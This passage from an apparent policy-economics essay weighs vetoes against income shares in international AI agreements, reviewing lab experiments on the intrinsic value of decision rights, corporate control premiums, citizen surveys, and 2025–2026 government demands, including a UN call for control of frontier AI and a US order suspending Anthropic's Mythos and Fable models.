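A veto has the advantage of coming earlier than the income. A follower can vote against a training run while the leader still needs the follower's chips or fears its response, whereas most of the income comes due after the leader has pulled ahead. A veto over the steps that lead to a decisive advantage may therefore work when a veto over how the leader uses that advantage would not. But the follower has to recognise the dangerous step in time, and a leader that wants the advantage has good reason to describe the run as routine or split it into smaller ones.

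Money can be safer than a veto if the leader pays early. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that benefits the giver can easily revoke need more credibility. The leader can't easily take back cash it has already paid. In the example, an immediate payment of 20 would fully compensate the follower, even if the leader later became unreliable. But most of the 100 may not exist yet, so the leader would have to pay out of its present income.

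Some control rights don't depend on the leader keeping its promise. A follower with a chip factory on its own territory can stop deliveries without anyone's permission. This power may not last, since a sufficiently advanced leader could build its own factory or seize the existing one. But the follower can use it while the leader's promises are losing their value, which it can't do with a claim to future profits.

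### Harm to others

Control can be worth having for the follower even if the leader pays everything it owes, because some decisions do damage that an income share doesn't cover. Suppose the leader can launch a new model several months early by skipping some tests. This adds 20 to the income, of which the leader gets 14 and the follower 6. It also makes accidents and attacks more likely, with expected damage of 5 to the leader and 25 to the follower.

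The leader gains 9 from the early launch, so it goes ahead. The follower loses 19, and the two together are worse off by 10. If the follower has a veto, it blocks the launch. The leader won't buy its consent, because it would pay at most 9 and the follower would need at least 19.

A larger income share is a poor substitute for the veto in this case. Even if the follower received all of the extra 20, it would still lose 5. The parties could try to discourage the launch by giving the follower so much of the income that the leader no longer gained from launching. The leader would have to receive less than 5 of the 20, leaving the follower more than 75%. At that split, the leader would also reject many worthwhile launches.

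Without a veto, the follower could offer the leader between 9 and 19 to wait, if it had the money and could prevent the leader from demanding payment again. A court that made the leader pay for all the damage would also stop the launch, but rival states have no such court.

A veto doesn't have to prevent worthwhile launches. If the early launch costs the follower only 10, its net loss is 4, while the leader still gains 9. Their combined payoff rises by 5, and the leader can buy the follower's consent for any amount between 4 and 9. A payment of 6.5 leaves each of them 2.5 better off.

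The veto can still cause deadlock if the follower exaggerates its cost. If it claims 14, it can ask for 8, and the leader will still accept. If it claims 16, it has to ask for at least 10, the leader refuses, and they both lose a launch that would have benefited them.

A veto also protects only the party that holds it. Suppose the early launch costs the follower 2 and costs other countries 30. The leader gains a net 9 and the follower a net 4, so both approve the launch, although it leaves the world worse off by 17. A larger income share for the follower would only make it more eager to launch. Countries outside the agreement would need a veto of their own, or a veto holder that had to consider their interests.

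### When more income makes control worth more

When parties disagree about what to do, a larger share of the income can make control more valuable to a party, so income and control can be complements. In *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control*, Eric Van den Steen (2010) studied people who have different beliefs about which course of action will succeed. Each thinks the project will do better under his own decisions, so the larger his share of the income, the more he expects to lose if someone else decides.

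Suppose an AI project will earn 100 if it chooses the right strategy and nothing if it doesn't. The leader favours one strategy and the follower another, and each believes its own has a 70% chance of being right and the other's a 30% chance. With a tenth of the income, the follower expects to earn 7 if it decides and 3 if the leader does, so control is worth 4 to it. With half the income, it expects 35 if it decides and 15 if the leader does, so control is worth 20.

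Van den Steen's result favours giving control to the party that receives most of the income. It doesn't imply that every party should have both control and income. If the leader receives 90% of the income, control is worth 36 to it and 4 to the follower, so the follower should be willing to sell. An AI company could use this result to argue that its shareholders should decide, and a state offered half of the profits could use it to argue for a substantial say.

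It also affects how the leader should pay for control. If the follower has a tenth of the income and the right to decide, it will give up that right for a fixed payment of 4. If the leader offers a larger percentage instead, it must raise the follower's share to about 23.3%, because the follower values each percentage point less when the leader decides. The leader thinks its strategy will probably work, so it expects the extra 13.3 percentage points to cost it about 9.3. Both parties would prefer the fixed payment, as long as the follower can rely on receiving it.

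A large income share for the follower can also give the leader more reason to hide profits. The earlier table assumed that the leader could shift profits without loss, but suppose that 30% of whatever it shifts is wasted, so it keeps 0.7 of each unit it hides. If the follower is entitled to 25% of reported profits, the leader keeps 0.75 of each unit it reports, so it loses by hiding profits. If the follower is entitled to 40%, the leader keeps only 0.6 of each unit it reports, so it gains by hiding them. A follower that negotiates an increase from 25% to 40% may therefore need a say over prices and asset transfers that it didn't need before.

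## Do people value control for its own sake?

A follower that wants a veto only to protect its income should be willing to sell the veto once it has a reliable guarantee of that income. If it still refuses, it may value having a say for its own sake. This is the intrinsic value of control, and the money someone gives up for it is a control premium. Economists have measured this premium mostly in individuals, using laboratory games played for small sums.

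In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had one participant, the principal, choose between keeping a decision and handing it to another participant, the agent. Principals often kept the decision even when handing it over would have earned them much more on average, and even when the agent's interests were close to their own. But a principal might have done this for instrumental reasons, because she expected the agent to make little effort or because she disliked risk.

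### How to price a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment that removes these reasons. A principal and an agent can carry out a project in one of two versions. In most of the games, the principal earns more from one version and the agent from the other. Whoever holds the decision right picks the version and chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only that person pays for the effort. In one game, the principal earns 220 points if her preferred version succeeds, 190 if the agent's version succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of E costs 0.01E² points.

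The principal starts with the decision right. The experimenters ask her for the lowest effort at which she would delegate it to the agent. The agent chooses his effort without knowing this threshold. If his effort meets the threshold, he gets the decision right. Otherwise the principal keeps it, and the project goes ahead with the version and effort she chose in advance.

The threshold is secret, so it can't influence the agent's effort, and the principal gains nothing by misstating it. Suppose she would be happy to delegate at an effort of 40 but sets the threshold at 60. If the agent has chosen 50, she keeps a decision she would rather have handed over. Whatever effort she expects from the agent, her best threshold is the level at which she doesn't mind who decides.

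Her choices in each game define two lotteries. The control lottery is the gamble she faces if she keeps the decision, and the delegation lottery is the one she faces if the agent's effort exactly meets her threshold and he picks his preferred version. In the second part of the experiment, she states the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each lottery. She sees 20 lotteries from ten games in random order. Nobody mentions delegation or tells her that the lotteries come from her earlier choices.

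Suppose a principal in the game above chooses an effort of 60, which costs her 36. Her control lottery pays 184 with a 60% chance and 64 with a 40% chance, or 136 on average. If she cared only about her average earnings, she would delegate to any agent whose effort was at least 40, because a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100 also average 136. Suppose she instead sets her threshold at 60, so that she delegates only to agents whose effort is at least 60. At that threshold, her delegation lottery pays 190 with a 60% chance and 100 with a 40% chance, or 154 on average. This implies that she is equally happy with control and an average of 136, or without control and an average of 154.

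This difference of 18 might partly reflect her attitude to risk, which is why the second part is necessary. Suppose she prices the control lottery at 130 and the delegation lottery at 150. Both prices already reflect her attitude to risk and any concern for the other person, because each lottery also lists that person's earnings. If holding the decision right is worth v to her, her indifference in the first part means that 130 + v = 150, so v is 20. A principal who placed no value on control itself would price both lotteries the same.

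The amount v combines the pleasure of deciding with any dislike of being subject to someone else's decision, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher than the control lotteries on average. At that rate, someone who earns 60 while in charge would want about 70 to let another person decide. Each principal's average gap across the ten games was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%. The average gap across principals was significantly above zero in every game. Principals with a large gap in one game tended to have large gaps in the others, though the correlation was moderate.

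Principals set the highest possible threshold for giving up a decision right, 100, in only 1.9% of cases. This suggests that the intrinsic value of a decision right leads people to demand more in exchange for it, but rarely to refuse to give it up.

When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the intrinsic value of control roughly doubled too, so it was closer to a percentage of the payoffs than a fixed amount. It was also higher when the principal and the agent had similar interests, possibly because people feel better about a decision that also benefits the other person. Instrumental value is lower in that case, because it matters less who decides when people want similar things. In another experiment, Bartling and Fischbacher found that some people would rather let someone else choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, so a decision right can also be a burden.

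If this pattern held in negotiations, allies who agree on most things might still give up a good deal to be in charge. Rivals might value control less for its own sake, but they would have stronger instrumental reasons to want it.

### Could the gap have another cause?

Bartling and colleagues found no correlation between the premium and principals' dislike of losses, which they measured with a series of coin-flip bets. Dislike of losses could have mattered because principals start with the decision right and might feel that handing it over is a loss. About 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that determined their earnings, so few seem to have thought they would be luckier rolling the dice themselves. Overconfidence is also an unlikely cause of the premium, because the chosen effort equals the chance of success and the principal has no skill to overrate.

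The gap was larger when the threshold was high, which is evidence against spite as an explanation. If an agent's effort falls short of the threshold, an annoyed principal might make little effort herself to reduce his earnings, which would lower the value of the control lottery. Only a very lazy agent falls short of a low threshold, so spite should make the gap largest when the threshold is low.

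People tend to overprice gambles that offer a small chance of a large prize, but the control lottery had the larger prize about as often as the delegation lottery did. The lotteries' average payoffs, which don't depend on how anyone prices them, also differed by 7.1%.

In 15.8% of cases, principals chose the lowest possible threshold, 1. Some of them might have been willing to pay to hand over the decision, and the method would then wrongly count their eagerness to delegate as a taste for control. An additional treatment found that principals were almost never willing to pay to delegate.

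Confusion is harder to rule out. Bartling and colleagues doubted that it would push the prices in one direction, but some mistakes don't cancel out. In the example, an effort of 60 gives the principal the highest average payoff from keeping control, so any other effort lowers the value of her control lottery. If she picked both her effort and her threshold at random, her control lottery would be worth 126.5 on average and her delegation lottery 145.5, so she would appear to give up 19 points for control even if she placed no value on it.

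Most principals weren't guessing. They saw the two lotteries side by side and could revise their choices. When the threshold that would maximise average earnings rose by 1 point from one game to another, the thresholds they chose rose by 0.74 points. Guessing would also have produced an especially large gap in average payoffs in the two games where both players want the same version, but in one of them the gap wasn't statistically significant. Smaller mistakes could still account for part of the 16.7%.

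These checks do not cover regret. A principal may expect to feel worse about a failure if she handed over the decision than if she made it herself. Whether this is a rival explanation is debatable, because wanting to avoid that feeling is itself a non-monetary reason to hold control.

Overconfidence could matter more when people bet on their own knowledge. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer. They also asked participants how likely each answer was to be right, so these estimates would reflect any overconfidence. Based on the estimates, participants who wanted to earn as much as possible would have bet on themselves about 56% of the time, but they did so about 65% of the time. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, point out that participants weren't choosing whether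 to influence anyone else's earnings, so a desire for power over their partners can't explain these bets.

### Self-reliance, independence or power?

The motive behind the premium affects what might replace a vote or a veto in an agreement. Someone who only dislikes interference from others might accept a rule that nobody can change. Someone who wants to carry out her own decisions would need something of her own to run. Neither substitute would satisfy someone who enjoys deciding for others.

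Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to separate these motives. They repeated the Zurich experiment at universities in France and Japan and analysed the choices of 274 principals. Each principal faced one of three replacements if she gave up the decision: another person, a computer program, or a program that decided on behalf of a person who had no say.

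Three motives could lead a principal to keep a decision instead of delegating it to another person. She may not want another person's decision to affect her (independence), she may want to affect someone else's earnings or decide for them (power), or she may want to carry out her own decision (self-reliance). If a program decides on behalf of a passive person, independence no longer matters. If nobody else is involved, only self-reliance remains.

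| Who decides if the principal delegates | Possible motives for keeping control | Premium in France (points) | Premium in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A program acting for a passive person | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A program, with nobody else affected | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the value of each motive. In France, independence was worth −1.1 points and power 5.9, and neither differed significantly from zero. In Japan, they were worth −12.1 and −9.5, which is weak evidence that people there disliked both. Self-reliance was worth 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan, and was the only motive with a clear positive effect in either country.

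However, the estimate for self-reliance is whatever premium remains when no other person is involved. If confused principals produce a false premium in all three conditions, it cancels out of the estimates for independence and power but stays in the estimate for self-reliance. The groups were also small, with about 40 to 60 principals each. Based on the standard errors, the effect of power in France could be between roughly −6 and 18 points.

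The program-only condition is the closest of these experiments to delegating a decision to AI. French principals wanted about as much compensation for handing the decision to a program as for handing it to a person, while Japanese principals wanted about 22 points more. But the program chose its effort at random, and people might behave quite differently towards an AI system they expected to make better decisions than they could.

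Neri and Rommeswinkel reached a different conclusion with a card game. One participant bids for the right to choose between two cards, one of which pays her more. If her bid fails, another participant picks a card without knowing which one she prefers, so she has an even chance of getting the higher-paying card. If the cards pay 100 and 30, the right to choose raises her average earnings from 65 to 100, so it is worth 35 to someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk.

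Neri and Rommeswinkel measured attitudes to risk in a separate game, then estimated the right's intrinsic value at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. With payoffs of 100 and 30, that adds 14 points. Participants were bidding for a right they didn't yet have, so the premium isn't limited to people reluctant to give something up.

In some rounds, the other participant earned the same from either card, so the successful bidder had no power over him. In another version, the successful bidder had only one card to pick from, but winning prevented the other participant from choosing for her. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the version and the statistical model. There was only weak evidence that people valued power or freedom of choice.

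This seems to contradict the French and Japanese results, in which independence had no positive value. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that their principals, who had already made their choices, mainly wanted to carry them out, and that this crowded out the wish for independence. The comparisons also differ, because the card game had no version in which a machine did the choosing. In the card game, a person who disliked depending on anything outside her control would therefore appear to dislike interference, while in France or Japan she would appear self-reliant. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because in extra treatments Ferreira and colleagues found no significant dislike of leaving the outcome to chance.

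Both experiments found that a desire for power over others explains little of the premium. But Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, found that a substantial fraction of people accept lower earnings for power over another person's earnings, even though that power brings them no benefit. Participants valued power more when they directly determined the other person's outcome, and its value to them also depended on how much discretion they had.

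Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, tested for the same preference among 1,800 people recruited online in six countries. Each participant chose repeatedly between two ways of dividing money between two strangers, until the researchers found two divisions that she considered equally good. They then matched her with two new strangers and asked how much she would pay to choose between the same two divisions herself instead of leaving the choice to someone else. Her own earnings didn't depend on which division was chosen, and she liked both equally, so her only reason to pay was to be the one who chose.

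The researchers found two such divisions for 1,514 of the participants. Of these, 41% would pay to choose, 40% would pay nothing, and 19% would pay to avoid choosing. The average participant would pay 2.5% of the money she had for this part of the experiment, or about 4 pence. Those who wanted to choose would pay 8.2% on average. An effect this small, partly offset by the people who dislike power, would be hard to detect in groups of about 50, which may be why the French and Japanese experiment didn't find it.

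People who would pay more for power also tended to care less about equality when dividing the money and to view strong leaders and army rule more favourably. These are correlations, but if such people compete harder for positions of power, those who govern AI may value control more than the public they represent.

### From a laboratory to a treaty

The basic finding has held up fairly well. An earlier version of the Zurich experiment with different payoffs produced a gap of 14.2%, and 33 of its 36 principals had a positive premium. In France and Japan, the average premium was between 13% and 25%, depending on country and condition, and 89% of principals had a positive premium. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment and extended it to teams. All these studies use essentially the same method, though, so they might share its errors.

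The sums were tiny, with an average Zurich premium of about 27 points, or 1.6 Swiss francs. Doubling the payoffs still leaves them far below the stakes of an AI agreement, where the percentage might be different. A student who gives up a sixth of a few francs to make her own decision might not give up a sixth of her future salary. Similarly, a state offered enough money to transform its economy might care much less about who decides. But people may care more about decisions on their country's security than about the choice between two versions of an abstract project.

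Most of the participants were students, although the online study of power drew on a broader group. They had no voters to answer to and no history with the person on the other side. The experimenters enforced every payment, so nobody had to worry that the other side would stop paying once it had control. The holder of a decision right also chose everything, whereas a seat on a treaty body usually gives its holder only one vote among many. That may give little satisfaction to someone who mainly wants to carry out her own decisions.

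The participants also paid for control out of their own earnings. A minister or chief executive who holds out for a veto may enjoy having it, but taxpayers or shareholders bear most of the cost.

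## Do companies and states value control for its own sake?

Cabinets and boards decide as groups, and groups often behave more like the calculating, self-interested people in economics textbooks than individuals do. A cabinet might therefore sell a veto for roughly what it is worth in money and security, even if each minister, acting alone, would ask for more. Buffat and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 by repeating the Zurich experiment with pairs of people acting as the principal.

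### When two people share a decision

In an experiment at the University of Cologne, 60 principals decided alone and another 60 decided in 30 pairs. Each pair could chat online without a time limit but had to agree on every choice. On average, individuals priced the delegation lotteries 17.0% above the control lotteries, and pairs priced them 17.6% above.

However, the premium varied widely between pairs. After the experiment, each member said whether they had felt excluded from the decisions and whether they had given up at some point. In 21 pairs, both members answered no to both questions. These pairs had an average premium of only 8.6%, and in four of the ten games it wasn't significantly different from zero. In the other nine pairs, at least one member had felt excluded or given up, and the average premium was 38.7%. If keeping control was worth 100 in money, the first group would want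 about 109 on average to let someone else decide, and the second group would want about 139.

Nobody assigned the pairs to get along or to quarrel, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. People who have little say within a pair may become more attached to the pair's say over outsiders. People who love control may also be harder to work with. Mistakes may also explain the difference, since random choices can create a false premium in this kind of experiment. Members of the pairs in conflict confirmed a proposal before discussing it 33% of the time, compared with 10% in the smooth pairs.

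If the pattern holds for governments, a united cabinet might sell a veto for close to its instrumental value, while a divided one would demand more. A divided cabinet also has practical reasons to demand more, because the ministry that loses a seat on a treaty body may not be the one that receives the money. But two strangers who must agree are a poor model of a board that votes by majority, or of a cabinet that one person dominates. Buffat and colleagues leave the effect of hierarchy to future research.

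### What buyers pay to run a company

Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, measured the value of control in deals worth far more than the payments in laboratory experiments. They compared the price per share that buyers paid for a controlling block with the market price just after the deal was announced. Other shareholders get only their part of the company's returns, so any extra the buyer pays should reflect benefits that only the controlling party receives.

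In January 1999, for example, the Ofer brothers' investment company bought 53% of Israel Corporation at 508 shekels a share, when the market price was 363. The 40% premium on those shares came to about 21% of the whole company's market value.

Dyck and Zingales studied 412 such sales made in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. Control was worth 14% of a company's share value in the average country, ranging from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The published version, Dyck and Zingales (2004), uses 393 sales and reports the same average and range. The value can be negative because control also has drawbacks. The owner of a large block has much of their wealth in one company, and may lose their reputation if it fails.

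Dyck and Zingales acknowledge that some owners enjoy being in charge, but doubt that this pleasure could justify premiums of millions of dollars. They point to material gains that outsiders find hard to prove in court, such as underpriced sales to the owner's other firms, or business opportunities that he learns of through the job and pursues for himself.

The differences between countries fit this explanation. Premiums were lower where the law protected small shareholders better, where more people read newspapers, and where companies complied with tax law. Tax inspectors look for the same hidden profits that small shareholders want to find. Buyers from countries with weak investor protection also paid more. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, studied 1999 to 2007 and found that the value of control fell significantly over time. A taste for command probably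 would not vary so much with tax enforcement, although an owner may enjoy control more when fewer people can challenge him.

The premium can also reflect a buyer's belief in his own judgement. Suppose the market values a company at 100 under its new owner, but he thinks he can make it worth 120. He would pay up to 60 for half of the shares, which other investors value at 50. If he pays 60, the method counts the extra 10 as a private benefit worth 10% of the company's value, even if he takes nothing from the other shareholders and doesn't enjoy being in charge. The premium also depends on bargaining. Albuquerque and Schroth (2009), in *The Determinants of the Block Premium and of Private Benefits of Control*, found evidence that whether a block sells for more or less than the market price depends on how well its holder could fight a takeover bid.

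Sale prices may also leave out the people who value control most. An owner's attachment to a family business, for instance, doesn't pass to the buyer. If a founder values being in charge at 30 and the only interested buyer values it at 10, they don't trade, and the founder never appears in the data. According to Bartling and colleagues, Dyck and Zingales warned that their own method might underestimate the value of control for such reasons.

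Failed deals may also help show whether companies value control for its own sake. In 1998, the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham planned what would have been the largest merger at the time. According to Bartling and colleagues, it failed because the top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what in the new company. The firms merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive retired. This suggests that the obstacle was partly personal, although the executives may also have disagreed about how to run the business.

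### Founders who stay in charge

Founders often have to choose between keeping control and attracting the people and money their company needs to grow. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, studied this choice using surveys of 6,130 American startups in technology and the life sciences. He gave each startup a control score from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and one if insiders held most of the board seats. About half of the startups answered more than once, so he could compare the same company at different levels of founder control. This removes the effect of company characteristics that stay constant.

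Wasserman's estimates imply that each extra point of founder control lowers a startup's valuation by about 14.6% to 18.0%. He reports the drop as 17.1% to 22.0%, but those percentages are relative to the lower valuation. He found no significant effect in startups up to two years old, but a clear one from the third year onwards.

One of his examples is Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology. Cirne gave investors three of the five board seats, and the board later replaced him as chief executive. His successor led the company to a $375 million sale, which Cirne admits he could never have achieved. Even so, at his next company, New Relic, Cirne used his own money for as long as he could, kept control of the board and remained chief executive.

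A founder who chooses to keep control may love being in charge or may believe that nobody else would run the company as well. Some founders keep control because they can't find investors. Investors may also pay more for promising companies and insist on board seats there, in which case the higher valuation would be part of the reason founders have less control.

Wasserman measured the value of the company, not the founder's stake, so keeping control could be profitable for the founder even if it makes the company less valuable. For example, a founder who owns 60% of a company worth 82 has a stake worth 49.2, while one who owns 45% of a company worth 100 has a stake worth 45.

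Wasserman leaves the founders' motives to future research, but he cites studies finding that MIT graduates who started technology companies cared more about independence and challenge than financial gain. Investors have good reason to avoid such founders. In another study he cites, two entrepreneurs said they had struggled to raise money because venture capitalists thought they cared too little about profit. The need for outside money may therefore keep some of the people most attached to control from running large companies, although the founders of a sought-after AI company might be able to set their own terms.

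### What would citizens accept for less control?

States' vetoes have no market price, so researchers have mostly surveyed citizens instead. Blesse and Heinemann (2019), in *Citizens’ Trade-offs in State Merger Decisions*, asked a representative sample of Germans about merging some of the country's 16 federal states. A merger could make public services cheaper, but each voter would have less influence over a larger state. The researchers randomly varied the savings they told respondents a merger would bring.

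Promised savings of at least €100 per person a year significantly increased support for a merger, while smaller savings had no effect. For a state with two million people, that is €200 million a year. The €100 figure is the level at which savings began to change opinions, not the price at which a typical citizen would give up regional self-rule. But Blesse and Heinemann consider €100 per person near the upper end of what mergers could realistically save.

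Part of the resistance was instrumental. People were less favourable to a merger if it would weaken their preferred party, presumably because they expected it to lead to policies they liked less. The savings had less effect, and in some cases none, on people who felt able to understand and influence politics. These people may value having a say for its own sake, or they may expect their influence to get them better policies.

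The savings also mattered less to people in states where politicians had discussed a merger. Blesse and Heinemann suggest that people find the promised savings less credible once a merger is a real possibility. If so, people may doubt that even a hypothetical payment for control would be paid. National governments would probably have stronger doubts, since German states share a constitution and courts, and citizens of a merged state would still have a vote in it.

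A conjoint experiment can put a price on control more directly. Researchers show people pairs of proposals, randomly vary several features at once, and ask which proposal they prefer. In a made-up example, removing a national veto from a defence agreement lowers support by 8 percentage points, and raising its cost by €50 per person lowers support by 4. If support keeps falling at that rate as the cost rises, the veto is worth about €100 per person. *What Would Europeans Want a European Defence Union to Look Like?* (Burgoon, van der Duin and Nicoli, 2023) used a conjoint experiment to study designs for European defence that differed in governance, financing and other features. But a price estimated this way would include the value of any protection people expected from the veto, so it would not show how much they value control for its own sake.

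British voters may have accepted an economic loss in exchange for more national control when they voted to leave the European Union in 2016. The Leave campaign's slogan was "Take back control". However, the vote doesn't show how much they would have given up for control, because some Leave voters expected no loss, and many wanted control in order to reduce immigration. Leeper (2020), in *Pricing Immigration*, asked British respondents to weigh lower immigration against realistic estimates of its economic cost, and found that they would admit more immigrants when restrictions were costly. This measures how much they value lower immigration, but not how much they value the right to set the level. In such a survey, someone who would accept any level as long as Parliament chose it might appear not to care about the issue.

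Research on international organisations deals more directly with who decides. *At What Cost?* (Brutger and Clark, 2021) argues that Americans weigh the cost of funding these organisations against the influence this gives the United States. *Developing Country Representation and Public Attitudes Toward International Organizations* (McDowell and Gueorguiev) reports experiments in Argentina, China, South Africa and Turkey in which people were more willing to support participation in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) if developing countries had a greater say in it. The paper attributes this partly to a belief that the process is more legitimate and partly to a belief that it produces better results. The first belief could reflect people valuing control for its own sake, whereas the second concerns what control achieves.

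### Can sovereignty and status be divided?

A state might also refuse to sell some of its control because it believes sovereignty can't be divided, as Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes argued in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. In practice, modern states do divide it. Countries that use the euro, for example, share a central bank but keep their own armies and most of their powers to tax.

Fearon doubted that indivisible issues explain many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, so one side can give way on one in return for money or a concession on another. States can also take turns or draw lots. He accepted that some issues become indivisible in practice, but thought the cause was usually something such as domestic politics rather than the issue itself. A leader who has told voters that a veto is sacred may be unable to give it up, even for compensation she would privately accept.

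Powell argued that states can avoid fighting even over a truly indivisible prize. In the earlier example of two equally matched states, an attack was worth 40 to each, while drawing lots for the whole 100 would be worth 50 to each. But the loser of the draw may still decide to fight, which is again a commitment problem.

Status is harder to share than control over a particular policy because it is a positional good, one whose value depends on others having less of it. If a treaty gives five states a veto, giving fifty more states a veto wouldn't take away anyone's power to block decisions, but it would make having a veto less prestigious. States can still gain status in different ways. For example, one might host an AI institution while another chairs its board. But dividing the offices works only if the states care about different distinctions, and it won't satisfy either state if both want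 to be seen as the leading AI power.

### Why a refusal proves little

A state may refuse to sell its veto because it doubts it will be paid, even if it places no intrinsic value on the veto. Suppose it would lose 25 in income and security by giving up the veto, and it refuses an offer of 30. If it were certain of being paid, its refusal would imply that it places an intrinsic value of more than 5 on the veto. But if it thinks it has only an 80% chance of being paid, the offer is worth 24, and it would refuse even with no intrinsic value at stake. To measure that value, an observer would have to know what the state expects to lose and how far it trusts the other side, and governments have good reason to hide both.

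Most other reasons for refusing would look the same from outside. A test would have to rule them out one by one.

| Why a state might refuse to sell | How a test could rule it out |
|---|---|
| It doubts that it will be paid | Pay before it gives up the right |
| It expects others to make worse decisions | Use a choice between options it likes equally |
| It wants to use the right in later bargaining | Make the choice immediate and final |
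| It fears setting a precedent, or losing status | Keep the choice secret |
| Its leader personally enjoys having the right | Repeat the test under different leaders |

The method that Gomez-Martinez and Herz used to measure individuals' taste for power could be adapted to test whether states value control for its own sake. Officials from a state would say how much of their ministry's budget they would pay to choose between two ways of dividing computing time among other countries, instead of letting officials from another state choose. Both divisions would be equally good for their own state, and the researchers would enforce whichever was chosen, so the only difference would be who decides.

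If the officials would pay 3 to make the choice in secret, they would appear to value making it at 3. If they would pay 10 when everyone could see who chose, the other 7 would reflect status, the precedent, or both. A second public test, announced in advance as the last of its kind, could help separate status from precedent. If the officials would pay only 8 in that test, the precedent was probably worth about 2 and status about 5. Whether status counts as intrinsic depends partly on the definition, since a state may want it for its own sake or because it brings allies and better terms in later negotiations.

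Even then, the price officials put on control might reflect their own preferences more than their state's, since they would be spending public money. If the price stayed about the same after an election brought in new ministers, it would more plausibly reflect the preferences of the state's institutions or public. If it changed sharply, a foreign government might do better to wait for new ministers than to raise its offer.

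Such a test would work best for small decisions, because researchers can specify their outcomes in advance. They couldn't do this for a decision to train a system whose abilities are unknown. A state might pay almost nothing to choose between two schedules for computing time, yet refuse to sell a veto over superintelligence at any price, and we couldn't learn from the test whether it refused out of fear or pride.

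## What do countries without frontier developers ask for?

Most countries have no frontier developer. Nobody has offered to buy a veto over advanced AI from them, so the best evidence of what they want is their governments' public requests and spending. Some ask for money or a say in decisions. Many ask for access to models, chips or expertise, which gives them no say in what developers build.

### Demands from Kigali to New Delhi

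In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawing on public, private and philanthropic money. The fund would pay for investment in Africa but would not give African states a claim on any AI company's profits, so it is closer to development finance than to an income right.

In July 2025, Brazil, India and South Africa joined the other members of BRICS in a statement that put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. China also belongs to BRICS, so the statement partly reflects the wishes of a leading AI power.

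India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, described it as the first global AI summit in the global south, with a focus on spreading the benefits of AI across all regions. The New Delhi Declaration that followed supported wider access to AI resources, but only on a voluntary basis.

India also worries that safety rules might keep countries that are behind from catching up. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, reports that India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities. A limit on new models, for example, would favor the countries that already have the best ones. India therefore has a reason to want to help write the rules, even if its main aim is access.

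### The call for control at the UN

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American leader signed at the launch.

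The signatories want AI companies to publish safety protocols, test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and tell each other about serious incidents. They also ask that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This would give a country the means to judge a model, but not necessarily to use it.

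The last demand is for UN members to explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. A member country would learn more about frontier AI and could argue its case. The text doesn't give the institution the power to stop a training run, and it doesn't specify how members would vote.

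Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. It also doesn't ask for a slowdown, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report based on Politico's coverage. Stubb told Politico he would prefer a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wanted to keep other options open. Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the issue because they are more focused. The choice of forum would affect who gets a say, since Kenya and Kazakhstan signed the statement but aren't members of either group.

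The table sorts these demands by what they would give the countries that make them.

| Type of demand | What governments have asked for | Where they asked |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A $60 billion fund for AI in Africa | Kigali declaration |
| Access | Wider access to AI resources | New Delhi Declaration |
| Access | Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | UN call |
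| Control | Mandatory tests before release, with independent evaluators | UN call |
| Control | An institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | UN call |
| Control | A central role for the UN in AI governance | BRICS statement |

When governments have asked for control, they have mostly asked for common rules and better information. None of the requests described above is for a fixed share of a developer's profits or a veto over a particular model. The requests may reflect what governments want, or the most they think they can get.

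### When the United States cut off Mythos and Fable

Many governments would be content with access to advanced AI if they could rely on it, but they can lose it quickly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

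According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. The order covered Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5, and applied to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

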